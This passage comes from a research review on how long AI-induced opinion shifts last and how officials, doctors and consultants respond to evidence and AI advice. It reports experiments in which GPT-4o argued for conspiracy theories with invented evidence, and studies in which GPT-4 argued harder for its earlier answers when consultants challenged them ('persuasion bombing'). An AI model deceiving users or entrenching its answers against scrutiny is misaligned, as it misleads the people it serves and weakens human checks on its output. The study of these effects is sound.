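| Conspiracy belief (2024) | 748 American believers, about 86% of whom returned | 2 months | 16.8 points | No significant change | About 100% |
| Policy opinions (2025) | British panel members who talked to GPT-4o | 1 month | | | 36% to 42% |
| Support for a tuition policy (Chen) | American panel members | 5 weeks | About 13 pp | About 5 pp | About 38% |
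| Policy opinions, AI (2026) | 2,782 British panel members in all groups | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Policy opinions, human persuaders (2026) | Same follow-up | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |
| Donation to charity, AI (2026) | British panel members | About 4.5 months | 21.3 pp of a £1 bonus | Not detectable | |

The conspiracy result is an outlier in how well it lasted. Average belief changed by 0.03 points (95% CI −2.24 to 2.31) between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up. Even if everyone who did not return had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, about three quarters of its initial size.

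However, the two-month result comes from only one experiment, since Costello and colleagues didn't follow up their second. The point figures also come from the original paper, which *Science* has flagged, though the corrected data archive still reports that the effect remained two months later. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments, but he didn't mention how long the effects lasted.

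The 2026 follow-up on policy opinions covers the longest interval and reached about 69% of the original participants. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister it, meaning they did not publish a plan for it before collecting the data. But they reused the preregistered statistical models from the original experiments, which left them less room to pick a favourable analysis.

AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, or 14% of its initial effect, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so it could have retained between about 3% and 26%. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but this doesn't show that it faded faster. If they had also retained 14%, 1.0 of their initial 7.3 points would have remained, which is well inside their interval of −1.1 to 1.9.

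Most of the fading seems to happen early. If an effect fell to 39% after one month and kept shrinking at the same rate, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The measured 14% suggests that a small part of the effect fades much more slowly, although the two experiments used different models and issues.

The donation follow-up measured a new decision, in which participants received another £1 bonus and chose how much to give to Save the Children. The AI group gave 1.4 points more than the canvassers' group, a difference that could be due to chance (95% CI −2.2 to 5.0). Its lead on the day had been 14.7 points.

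Three smaller studies followed people for about two weeks, on values and habits of mind instead of policies:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports on 400 people, some of whom had a conversation designed to make them more aware that they might be wrong. Retention after 14 days was 102%, but the interval also allows a loss of about half the effect.
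- In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one chatbot argued from moral duties and another from the consequences of actions. After two weeks, the shift towards duties had partly faded, while the shift towards consequences had not changed significantly. Each group had only about 60 people.
- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 47 people, with an average age of 22.6, for 14 to 16 days.

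Two weeks is too short to compare these results with those on policy opinions, where more than half of the shift had disappeared after a month.

### Why conspiracy beliefs held and policy opinions faded

The difference in timing can't explain this contrast, because the change in conspiracy beliefs held for two months and the change in policy opinions faded within one. One plausible reason is that the conspiracy conversations corrected a factual mistake. Suppose someone thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, and the AI tells her that a rod along the top held it out. That answers her reason for believing, and most of what she later reads about the landing will agree with the AI's answer. In *Just the Facts*, banning the AI from using facts was the only change that clearly made the conversations less persuasive, which fits this explanation.

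People rarely hold a policy opinion because of a single mistake. If a chatbot persuades a panel member to support a wealth tax, she will keep hearing good arguments against it from newspapers, politicians and friends. She may also answer a survey based on whatever comes to mind at the time, and after ten months she will have forgotten most of the chatbot's claims.

The fading also doesn't seem to be specific to AI. Opinion changes produced by human persuaders faded at least as much, and so did those produced by a teacher's video in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Careless reading is another possible cause, because psychologists have found that opinions people change without much thought tend not to last. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections than the human persuaders' shorter ones did. If that mattered much,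 AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it didn't.

The conspiracy trials also differed from the policy trials in that their participants were American, the AI responded to reasons each participant had written down, and the statement being rated came from the participant's own account. None of these experiments followed the same people on both a factual belief and a policy opinion, so the explanation based on later opposing arguments remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a corrected factual belief would also fade when someone kept arguing against the correction.

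### What repeated conversations might do

People who use an assistant at work talk to it repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues say the real-world consequences of AI's persuasiveness may depend on how often people talk to it, and they call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

The one-month figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month on the same issue, each adds E points, and a share r of any effect remains a month later. After n conversations, the total effect is

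E × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each conversation adds 10 points (E = 10) and 39% of the effect remains when the next one starts (r = 0.39), the effect would be 10 points after the first conversation, 13.9 after the second and 15.4 after the third, and would level off at about 16.4. After that, it would still fall to about 6.4 just before each new conversation.

This probably overstates the build-up, because the second conversation contains fewer new arguments than the first. If later conversations only refreshed the listener's memory, the effect would return to 10 points each month and fall to 3.9 in between. Repetition would then maintain the effect without increasing it much. That would still matter for an official, because the effect on her opinion would be near its peak whenever she had to decide.

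Researchers have begun to test repeated conversations, but mostly not with an AI that argues for one side of a policy question. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset from 770 Italian adults who each discussed climate change, math anxiety, or health misinformation with the same chatbot in four weekly sessions. The data include measures of persuasion after each session, so other researchers can study how a chatbot's influence develops.

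*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) also covers four weeks. The chatbot consistently corrected participants' mistakes about which items were true, and its influence may have grown over time. But when participants later judged new items without it, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points a week. They relied on the chatbot for correct answers and did not learn to judge items well on their own.

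In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study of personal advice, people felt closer to the chatbot after each session and rated it more competent, whether or not it had personal data. Their willingness to follow its advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session. Participants whose chatbot either had no personal data or remembered earlier sessions also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice. The topic was relationships, so the result may not hold for government business. If it did, regular use would weaken one of an official's main protections, hearing from other people.

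Repeated exposure can also weaken a persuader's influence. In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank across the ten questions, mainly when it argued for wrong answers.

### When people hear the other side

Each listener in the 2026 contests talked to one persuader at a time, and nobody argued the other side. The contests therefore show whether an AI or a debater has the larger effect alone, but not what happens when both try to persuade the same person.

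The closest evidence on opposing conversations comes from the experiments in which Costello and colleagues had an AI promote conspiracy theories. In the first, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points, and a second AI's rebuttal then lowered it by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending 3.2 points below where it had started.

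One participant began 49% confident that the government uses chemical trails from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the rebuttal.

The second conversation more than cancelled the first, but it had several advantages. It came last, it answered the first AI's specific claims, and participants had just learned that the first AI had deceived them. The researchers measured belief straight afterwards and never reversed the order of the conversations. A rival adviser could seldom show that the other side had lied, particularly if a chatbot had used true but selective facts. These results show that people can quickly drop a belief an AI has just given them, but not that two honest cases of equal strength would cancel exactly.

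*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested persuasion and opposition in one conversation. In the experiment, 480 Japanese crowd workers chatted with a persuading AI and a second AI that played a fellow participant. People changed their attitudes less when the second AI kept objecting and stayed unpersuaded. As the title suggests, they tended to follow it when it gave in. Part of its influence may have come from its example rather than its arguments. An official might likewise be swayed by seeing a colleague change his mind, whatever the colleague's reasons.

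People's opinions can shift even when they hear both sides. In the debates by Belluzzo and colleagues, people who read both cases tended to move towards the side they thought had won.

If opposing effects simply add up, an AI that shifts listeners 13.9 points one way and an elite debater who shifts them 8.3 points the other way would leave a net shift of 5.6 points towards the AI's position. Two equally persuasive AIs would leave an average shift of zero. This is only a starting assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues measured those effects on positions the debaters had chosen as the easiest to argue, so arguing the opposite side might be harder. The second speaker can also answer the first, as the rebuttal in the conspiracy experiments did.

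An average effect of zero could also result from individual shifts in opposite directions. These could cancel out across an electorate, but a single judge or minister makes one decision, which could shift in either direction.

### A decision the same day, and one after weeks of briefings

The table applies the measured retention figures to the immediate effect of 12.9 points from the 2026 follow-up, to show how much the timing of a decision can matter. These results come from panel members, and the immediate effect on an official would probably be smaller.

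| When the person decides | Share of the effect left | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 100% | 12.9 |
| After one month | 36% to 42% | 4.6 to 5.4 |
| After 5 to 10 months | 14% | 1.9 |

A commander who consults a chatbot and gives an order within the hour, or a judge who consults one and rules on an urgent application the same afternoon, acts while the effect is at its largest and probably before anyone has argued the other side. Neither has time to check much, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that a false claim can have its full persuasive effect until someone rebuts it.

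When someone decides after a month of briefings, more than half of the chatbot's effect has already faded, even before counting the effect of opposing arguments. If effects add up, a single opposing briefing the day before the decision, as persuasive as an elite debater (8.3 points), would outweigh the 5 points left from the chatbot. Panel members presumably met some opposing arguments in ordinary life during the month, so the retention figures already include their influence. A minister with rival advisers would meet many more, so for her the figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

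The effect may last longer if she keeps going back to the chatbot during those weeks, because it can renew its arguments and answer her advisers' objections. A mistaken factual belief, such as that a supplier had failed a safety test, might also last longer than an opinion. Beliefs of this kind persisted for two months in the conspiracy trial, though they are also the easiest for her staff to check, provided she mentions them.

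A decision can also have effects after the opinion behind it has changed. Participants in the donation contest had already given their money by the time the effect on new donations disappeared. A minister may return to her old view of a programme a month after cancelling it, but by then the contractor may have laid off its engineers.

Even when a decision is slow, an early conversation could have a lasting influence if it determines which options are considered. A minister who asks a chatbot for options on the first day may tell her officials to study two and drop a third. Weeks later, the chatbot's effect on her opinion may have faded, but her rival advisers will be arguing about the two remaining options.

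## What experiments with policymakers show about how they take in evidence

The figures for how far a persuasive conversation shifts an opinion, and how quickly the shift fades, were measured in members of the public. A limited search found no experiment in which an AI tried to change the opinions of serving officials. In the closest study, Kreps and Kriner sent AI-written letters to US state legislators and counted the replies, but did not measure whether the legislators' opinions changed.

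Researchers have, however, tested how politicians and civil servants respond to evidence from other sources, such as evaluations of public programmes and tables of performance figures. These experiments test whether officials change their beliefs, and sometimes their policies, when given new facts. They are only indirect evidence about AI persuasion, because no chatbot took part and nobody debated with the officials.

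### What Brazilian officials did with a study

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, whose conferences attract thousands of local politicians. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide control over local schools, preventive health care and taxes. Few other officials who make such decisions are numerous enough for a large experiment.

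The first experiment had 764 participants from 579 municipalities. Almost half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. Each worked alone on a tablet:

1. The official estimates how much a programme for young children would raise their test scores in her own municipality.
2. She learns where researchers evaluated a programme of this kind and how many people the study covered, but not what it found.
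3. She says how many of her 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States she would give up to see the result.
4. A computer draws a price, and she sees the result if the price is within her offer. The price was usually zero, so 80% to 90% of officials saw the result whatever they had offered.
5. She estimates the effect in her own municipality again.

Officials offered 45 tickets on average, and almost all offered at least one. Their second estimate was a weighted average of their first estimate and the study's result, with a weight of about 0.37 on the study. For example, an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read about a study that found 0.1 would typically have lowered her estimate to about 0.29.

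About 28% of participants did not change their estimate, 43% moved part of the way towards the study's estimate, 13% went past it and 15% moved in the opposite direction. Some of this variation comes from rounding, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1, which hid small changes and made others look larger than they were.

The researchers found no sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and dismiss evidence that doesn't. Officials gave more weight to results that went against their leaning (about 0.34) than to results that reinforced it (0.22).

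Officials were less good at judging the quality of the evidence. They gave large studies more weight than small ones, but not nearly enough. One study in Colombia was 10.9 times as large as one in Jamaica and, by the researchers' calculation, should have counted 10.9 times as much relative to the official's earlier belief, but it counted only 1.8 times as much. Officials also gave studies from the United States as much weight as those from Colombia and Jamaica. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials did prefer larger studies and research from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies, which are usually weaker evidence of cause and effect. Citing a small or poorly designed study may therefore do little to weaken a persuader's case, unless someone on the official's staff checks it.

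The experiment measured officials' beliefs only minutes after they saw the result, and some may have felt they ought to respond to it. But they did not simply repeat the study's figure, as people trying to please the researchers might have done.

### From a 45-minute session to a new tax policy

The second experiment measured what mayors did, using a sample of 1,818 who attended a national convention in late 2016. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter described several trials in which such letters had increased tax payments, and attendees received a short printed summary.

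Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked municipal staff and mayors whether their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, which gives a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points, so the result is borderline statistically significant. The estimates from mayors and from tax staff were almost the same, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

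Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect averaged over everyone invited was about 4 points. That attendance rate is still far above the roughly 1% of people who reply to unsolicited political messages, probably because a trusted association invited mayors who were already at its convention.

Beliefs had also changed. At the follow-up, both mayors' and tax staff's estimates of how much the letters increase tax payments were about 20% closer to the figure the presenter had given, which means the new belief had spread to people who were not in the room. Nobody measured the mayors' beliefs right after the session, so the share of the initial change that remained is unknown. Still, the effect lasted more than a year, whereas the policy opinions of British panel members had lost most of their shift within months. This fits the idea that a corrected belief about a fact lasts longer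 than a shift in opinion, although a municipality that sends letters every year also has a constant reminder of them.

Hjort and colleagues think the evidence about the letters' effectiveness caused the change, but they acknowledge other explanations. Some mayors may simply have learned that such letters exist. About a third of the control group already used them, but the idea was still new to many. The session could also have made tax collection seem more urgent, although it had no effect on the use of financial incentives to pay on time. Finally, a recommendation with no evidence behind it might have worked just as well. If so, an AI assistant that suggests a cheap option to a busy official could influence her without much of an argument.

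The policy was also easy to adopt. Reminder letters cost little, bring in money and offend few people. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to adopt them as those who could, but because the policy was so uncontroversial, this finding gives little idea of how electoral pressure would affect a harder choice. Cancelling a weapons programme would eliminate jobs, break contracts and anger allies, and evidence of the same quality might have no effect.

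### Evidence that politicians don't want

Research on Danish politicians is less encouraging about persuading with facts. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) expected politicians to reject evidence that contradicted their attitudes, but expected more evidence to overcome this resistance. Their survey experiments had 954 participants, according to The Living Library's short notice of the article.

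Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that politicians' attitudes affected how they read performance figures for public services. The politicians saw figures for two suppliers and said which had done better, a question with only one correct answer. The pattern was the same for schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance. Christensen and Moynihan draw a similar conclusion from experiments in which Danish city councillors used a table of user satisfaction to pick the best provider of elder care.

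In one experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave some politicians more information than others but kept the gap between the two suppliers the same. The researchers report in Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that the extra information strengthened the influence of prior attitudes. A longer table may have given politicians more figures to defend the answer they preferred.

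This matters because AI's lead over human persuaders seems to come largely from the number of claims it makes. If an official treats a long list of claims as the Danish politicians treated a long table, she will find something in it to support her own side, and the extra claims could be useless or counterproductive. But a chatbot, unlike a table, can respond to the figure she picks out and to her reasoning, and the conspiracy trials suggest that answering a person's own reasons can shift even a firm belief.

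The Danish and Brazilian results may differ because of the subject. Few politicians have staked their reputation on whether a childhood programme raises test scores by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, but views about who should run schools and care services are often part of a politician's identity. Evidence could therefore persuade the same minister on how to collect a tax but not on whether to privatize a hospital. The tasks also differed, since the Danish politicians had to read a table correctly and the Brazilian officials had to revise a number they had just given.

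### Why a firm belief should move less

Probability theory gives a reason to expect smaller shifts in people who are sure of their views. A Bayesian listener, who revises her beliefs as probability theory prescribes, treats her prior belief and the new evidence as two uncertain estimates of the same thing and averages them, giving more weight to the more certain one.

Let s be the spread of her prior, as a standard deviation, and e the noise she perceives in the evidence, which is how far off she thinks it could be. The certainty of each estimate is one divided by its spread squared, so the evidence gets a weight of

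(1/e²) / (1/e² + 1/s²) = s² / (s² + e²)

and her opinion shifts by that weight multiplied by the gap between her prior and the evidence.

Suppose a minister's support for a programme is 70 on a 0–100 scale, and a chatbot's case against it, taken at face value, would justify a rating of 30, a gap of 40 points. She doesn't fully trust the chatbot, so e is 30. This invented example illustrates how strongly the shift depends on her certainty.

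| Her prior | s | Weight on the evidence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely formed | 30 | 50% | 20 points |
| Loose | 20 | 31% | 12.3 points |
| Firm | 8 | 7% | 2.7 points |

With a spread of 20, she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the right rating lies between 50 and 90. With a spread of 8, the two-thirds range is 62 to 78. Years of work on a subject might easily produce the narrower spread, and the conversation then has less than a quarter of the effect it has on someone with the wider one.

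Better evidence can make up for a firm prior. The minister with a spread of 8 shifts by 8.9 points if her staff check the chatbot's case and she comes to see it as much more reliable, with e at 15 instead of 30. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with e at 30, would shift her by 16.6 points. But a chatbot's ten claims aren't independent, because one system chose them all, possibly to mislead, and a longer list doesn't reduce her doubt about its motives.

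### Do officials follow the formula?

One part of the Brazilian data fits Bayesian updating well. Some officials saw a second study after the first. A Bayesian would be more certain by then and would give the new evidence less weight. If the first study received a weight of 0.37 and the second is equally reliable, the formula predicts a weight of 0.27 for the second, and the measured weight was 0.26. The studies differed in size and fewer people saw a second one, so the close match is partly luck.

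Unlike that experiment, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) asked officials how certain they were. It tested 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff or researchers. None were ministers, but ministers often rely on briefings from people in such jobs.

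Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of imaginary cash payment and school meal programmes on school enrolment, which measured how large an effect they expected and how sure they were. They then saw made-up study results that were, at random, better or worse than they had expected, and assigned probabilities again.

Some of the results support the formula. People who were very familiar with a type of programme typically changed their estimates less. But policymakers were more certain and more optimistic than researchers, even though they said they knew less about the programmes.

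Despite that certainty, the policymakers gave the new results about as much weight as workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, whom Vivalt and Coville tested for comparison. Researchers and aid-agency staff gave the results less weight than the Mechanical Turk workers did. There were only about 80 policymakers, and the margin of error on the weight they gave the results was roughly 0.18 either way, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between them and the Mechanical Turk workers.

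In every group, the median person also moved further than the formula predicts from their reported certainty and the margins of error in the studies they saw. People may report more certainty than they feel, or underestimate how noisy evidence is. A forecast of how far an official will move would therefore probably be too low if it took their reported certainty at face value. The weights were noisy, and only 55% fell between 0 and 1, as the formula requires.

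All groups tended to give more weight to good news about a programme than to bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that, after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for a Bayesian with the same prior, and would be too sure of that estimate. The Brazilian officials showed no clear bias towards good news. If the bias is real, it would be easier for a chatbot to persuade a minister that her programme works better than she thought than to persuade her to cancel it.

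In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small sum of real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw larger estimated effects for cash payments allocated 7.1 percentage points more of the money to those payments. The participants had nothing at stake themselves, just as an official has nothing at stake when spending public funds.

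### Unfamiliar questions

A new energy minister who has spent her career in local government may have to choose between two reactor designs, and a general may have to decide whether a strike is lawful. Their prior beliefs on such questions may be as weakly held as anyone's. In the formula, a weakly held prior gives a shift of 12 points, compared with 2.7 for a firmly held one.

The Brazilian officials show how much people with the same job can disagree. Their estimates of the childhood programme's effect in their own municipality averaged 0.42 standard deviations, with a spread of 0.22 between officials. Municipalities differ, and some officials probably guessed, but the spread is too wide for most of them to have known the effect, even though education was part of their work.

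An official who knows little about a subject may still be certain, as the policymakers in the World Bank experiment were. Her certainty probably does not protect her from persuasion, because those policymakers changed their estimates about as readily as Mechanical Turk workers did. Asking someone who knows the subject is a better protection, but it works only if she recognizes that the question is outside her knowledge and the person she asks has not relied on the same chatbot.

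Experience can also increase an official's exposure to persuasion. In Brazil, officials whose municipalities had already run a childhood programme offered more lottery tickets in exchange for research on it than other officials. They may have wanted the information because they were spending money on the policy. If AI assistants attract the same interest, officials will consult them most on the subjects they work on. Each conversation should have the smallest effect on those subjects, but officials also have the most power there to act on what they learn.

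### The knowledge result from the AI contests

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed AI's lead over human persuaders in the 2026 contests. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two did. One was how much the listener already knew about the issue. AI led by 7.0 percentage points among less informed listeners and by 5.4 among better informed ones.

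This gap between two persuaders is not the effect of AI on experts, since either of the two sets of hypothetical effects in the table would produce it.

| Listeners | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informed | 14.0 pp | 7.0 pp | 7.0 pp |
| Better informed, first possibility | 14.0 pp | 8.6 pp | 5.4 pp |
| Better informed, second possibility | 9.4 pp | 4.0 pp | 5.4 pp |

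One possibility is that knowledge gives no protection against AI, and informed listeners are only more responsive to humans than less informed listeners are, perhaps because they can follow a compressed argument. Another is that AI loses a third of its effect on informed listeners. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure AI's effect against the control group separately at each level of knowledge.

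The other characteristic was the listener's starting opinion. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to the position (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those who began relatively in favour (at the 75th), who had less room to move. Among those who began opposed, 48% supported the position after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Opposition alone did not protect listeners much from persuasion, but the debaters chose these issues because they thought them easy to argue, and few panel members would have held a view as firm as a minister's on her own programme.

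Panel members probably also varied little in how much they knew, so the difference between 7.0 and 5.4 points can't be confidently extended to an official.

### Whom the panels represent

Running the same experiment on officials and on the public can test whether panel members are a fair guide to officials. Good Authority reports that the Danish researchers repeated their experiments on a representative sample of 1,000 citizens and got roughly the same results as with politicians. The comparison between policymakers and Mechanical Turk workers also suggests that the two groups respond similarly, although it is less precise.

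These comparisons suggest that holding office does not change how a person processes evidence, but they don't show that officials would change their views as much as panel members would in the same conversation. Both groups may average their prior with the evidence in much the same way but start with different values of s and e in the formula. If so, a panel trial would predict a minister's response reasonably well when she faces an unfamiliar question, but poorly when she is defending a policy she designed.

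The experiments on officials have sampling problems. About 38% of the mayors attending the Brazilian conferences took part in the first experiment, and roughly a third of eligible people at the World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops completed the survey. The workshops were for people who wanted to evaluate their programmes, so they probably attracted officials who were unusually open to evidence. The samples also included only local politicians and mid-level staff, not ministers, senior judges or generals.

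The experiment on reminder letters comes closest to a real decision. The mayors had more than a year, their own staff and competing demands on their budgets, and some still adopted the policy. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a chatbot in place of the presenter, have it argue for a cheap, well-tested policy, and count the municipalities that adopt it. They would not have to talk anyone into a bad decision, which removes the main ethical objection to testing AI persuasion on officials.

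The small number of officials is a harder obstacle. Suppose a chatbot made mayors 5 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy. By the rule of thumb that a study can reliably detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors, a study with the same attendance as the Brazilian one would need about 16,000 municipalities to detect this effect, but Brazil has 5,570. If every invited mayor talked to the chatbot, about 2,200 municipalities would be enough.

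## Professionals who rely on AI in their work

The officials in those experiments read evidence that other people had prepared. An official who asks a chatbot for advice is more like a doctor or a consultant who uses one at work, and researchers have tested such professionals with real language models.

Most of these studies measure reliance rather than a shift in opinion. Reliance is how often someone follows the AI's advice. The questions usually have right answers, so the researchers can see when the AI leads a professional into a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it automation bias.

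### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

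Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given recommendations without errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7).

This average understates the damage, because only three of the six cases contained an error. If the doctors' performance on the other three was unaffected, they lost about 28 points on the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, their loss on the flawed cases would be about 28 / 0.7 = 40 points.

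Both groups had ChatGPT, so the gap between them combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from right advice. That help may have been small. In a 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. Three groups saw GPT-4's answers in different formats, and another group had no AI. The researchers didn't add errors to the answers because GPT-4 already made enough mistakes.

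| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 pp (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 pp (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 pp | 30.4% |

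Radiologists followed a wrong suggestion from GPT-4 far more often when it came first in a list of five possibilities than when it came in another format, although a list looks the most cautious. This comparison rests on only four to seven wrong cases per format, and GPT-4 did not get the same cases wrong in each. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without AI. If the pattern is real, a chatbot that gives a minister a ranked list of options may steer her towards the first option more strongly than a single recommendation would.

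Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

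| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 pp |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 pp |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 pp |

The most experienced group's accuracy fell about three fifths as much as the least experienced group's. These suggestions came with no argument, so a system that people believe to be competent can mislead experts without persuading them in the ordinary sense.

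Professionals at work may be less compliant than these experiments suggest. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned half of the officers to use software in which a language model commented automatically on their notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice in full 19.5% of the time, followed it in part 57.3% of the time and ignored it 23.2% of the time. The experts considered 72% of these decisions unjustified.

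In those clinics, the larger problem was that staff ignored good advice. The alerts were unrequested and interrupted people with patients waiting, whereas an official who types a question into a chatbot wants the answer. The laboratory trials are probably closer to the official's situation, but they removed most of the ordinary pressures that lead people to ignore advice on a screen.

### Assistants with no side to argue

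GPT-4 misled the radiologists without any instruction to persuade them. An ordinary assistant might also influence officials' politics if its answers lean one way. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured this lean by giving 43 models the same bills, court cases and survey questions that American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters had responded to. Most models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions on different issues cancelled out. A single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on immigration, for example, and to the right of strong Republicans on another question.

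The researchers then had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position, but this effect came entirely from instructions telling some models to argue for one side. Those instructions added more than 10 points compared with conversations without them, in which the researchers detected no shift. The margin of error for that result ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

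A single conversation with an ordinary assistant therefore seems unlikely to change a voter's position on a policy. The result doesn't cover an official who uses the same assistant every day for a year. It also doesn't rule out that officials could make the kind of mistake the doctors made, which was about a fact. A minister who reads a false claim that a supplier failed its safety tests may cancel the contract without changing her political views.

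### Consultants who challenged the AI

The usual safeguard against such mistakes is for a professional to check the AI's answer. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo and colleagues, studied management consultants who did this by questioning GPT-4 itself while using it to develop recommendations on a business problem. According to Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, the more the consultants checked facts, pointed out flaws or disagreed, the harder GPT-4 argued for its earlier answer. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

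MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that GPT-4's replies appealed to the consultants' logic, trust and emotions, and contained large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. This fits the finding that AI persuades by making many claims, since it can respond to each challenge with more of them.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study included 244 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, while Ferrazzi and Smith report 72. The 72 may be the consultants whose exchanges the researchers analysed in detail.

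Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the whole arrangement of keeping a human in the loop "is compromised", but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The record of what GPT-4 wrote shows which tactics it used, but measuring their effect would require a comparison with an AI that reconsidered when challenged. Downes, a commentator on education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its first recommendation.

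The study gives a good reason not to treat a chatbot's defence of its own answer as a check on that answer. An official who doubts a figure would learn more from the original document.

### How a good record affects trust

An assistant's wrong answer might be more persuasive if the assistant has been right many times before. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that had hidden instructions to argue for one answer.

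The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often it persuaded the participant.

| Adviser | Participants | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
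|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experiment 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| AI, experiment 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
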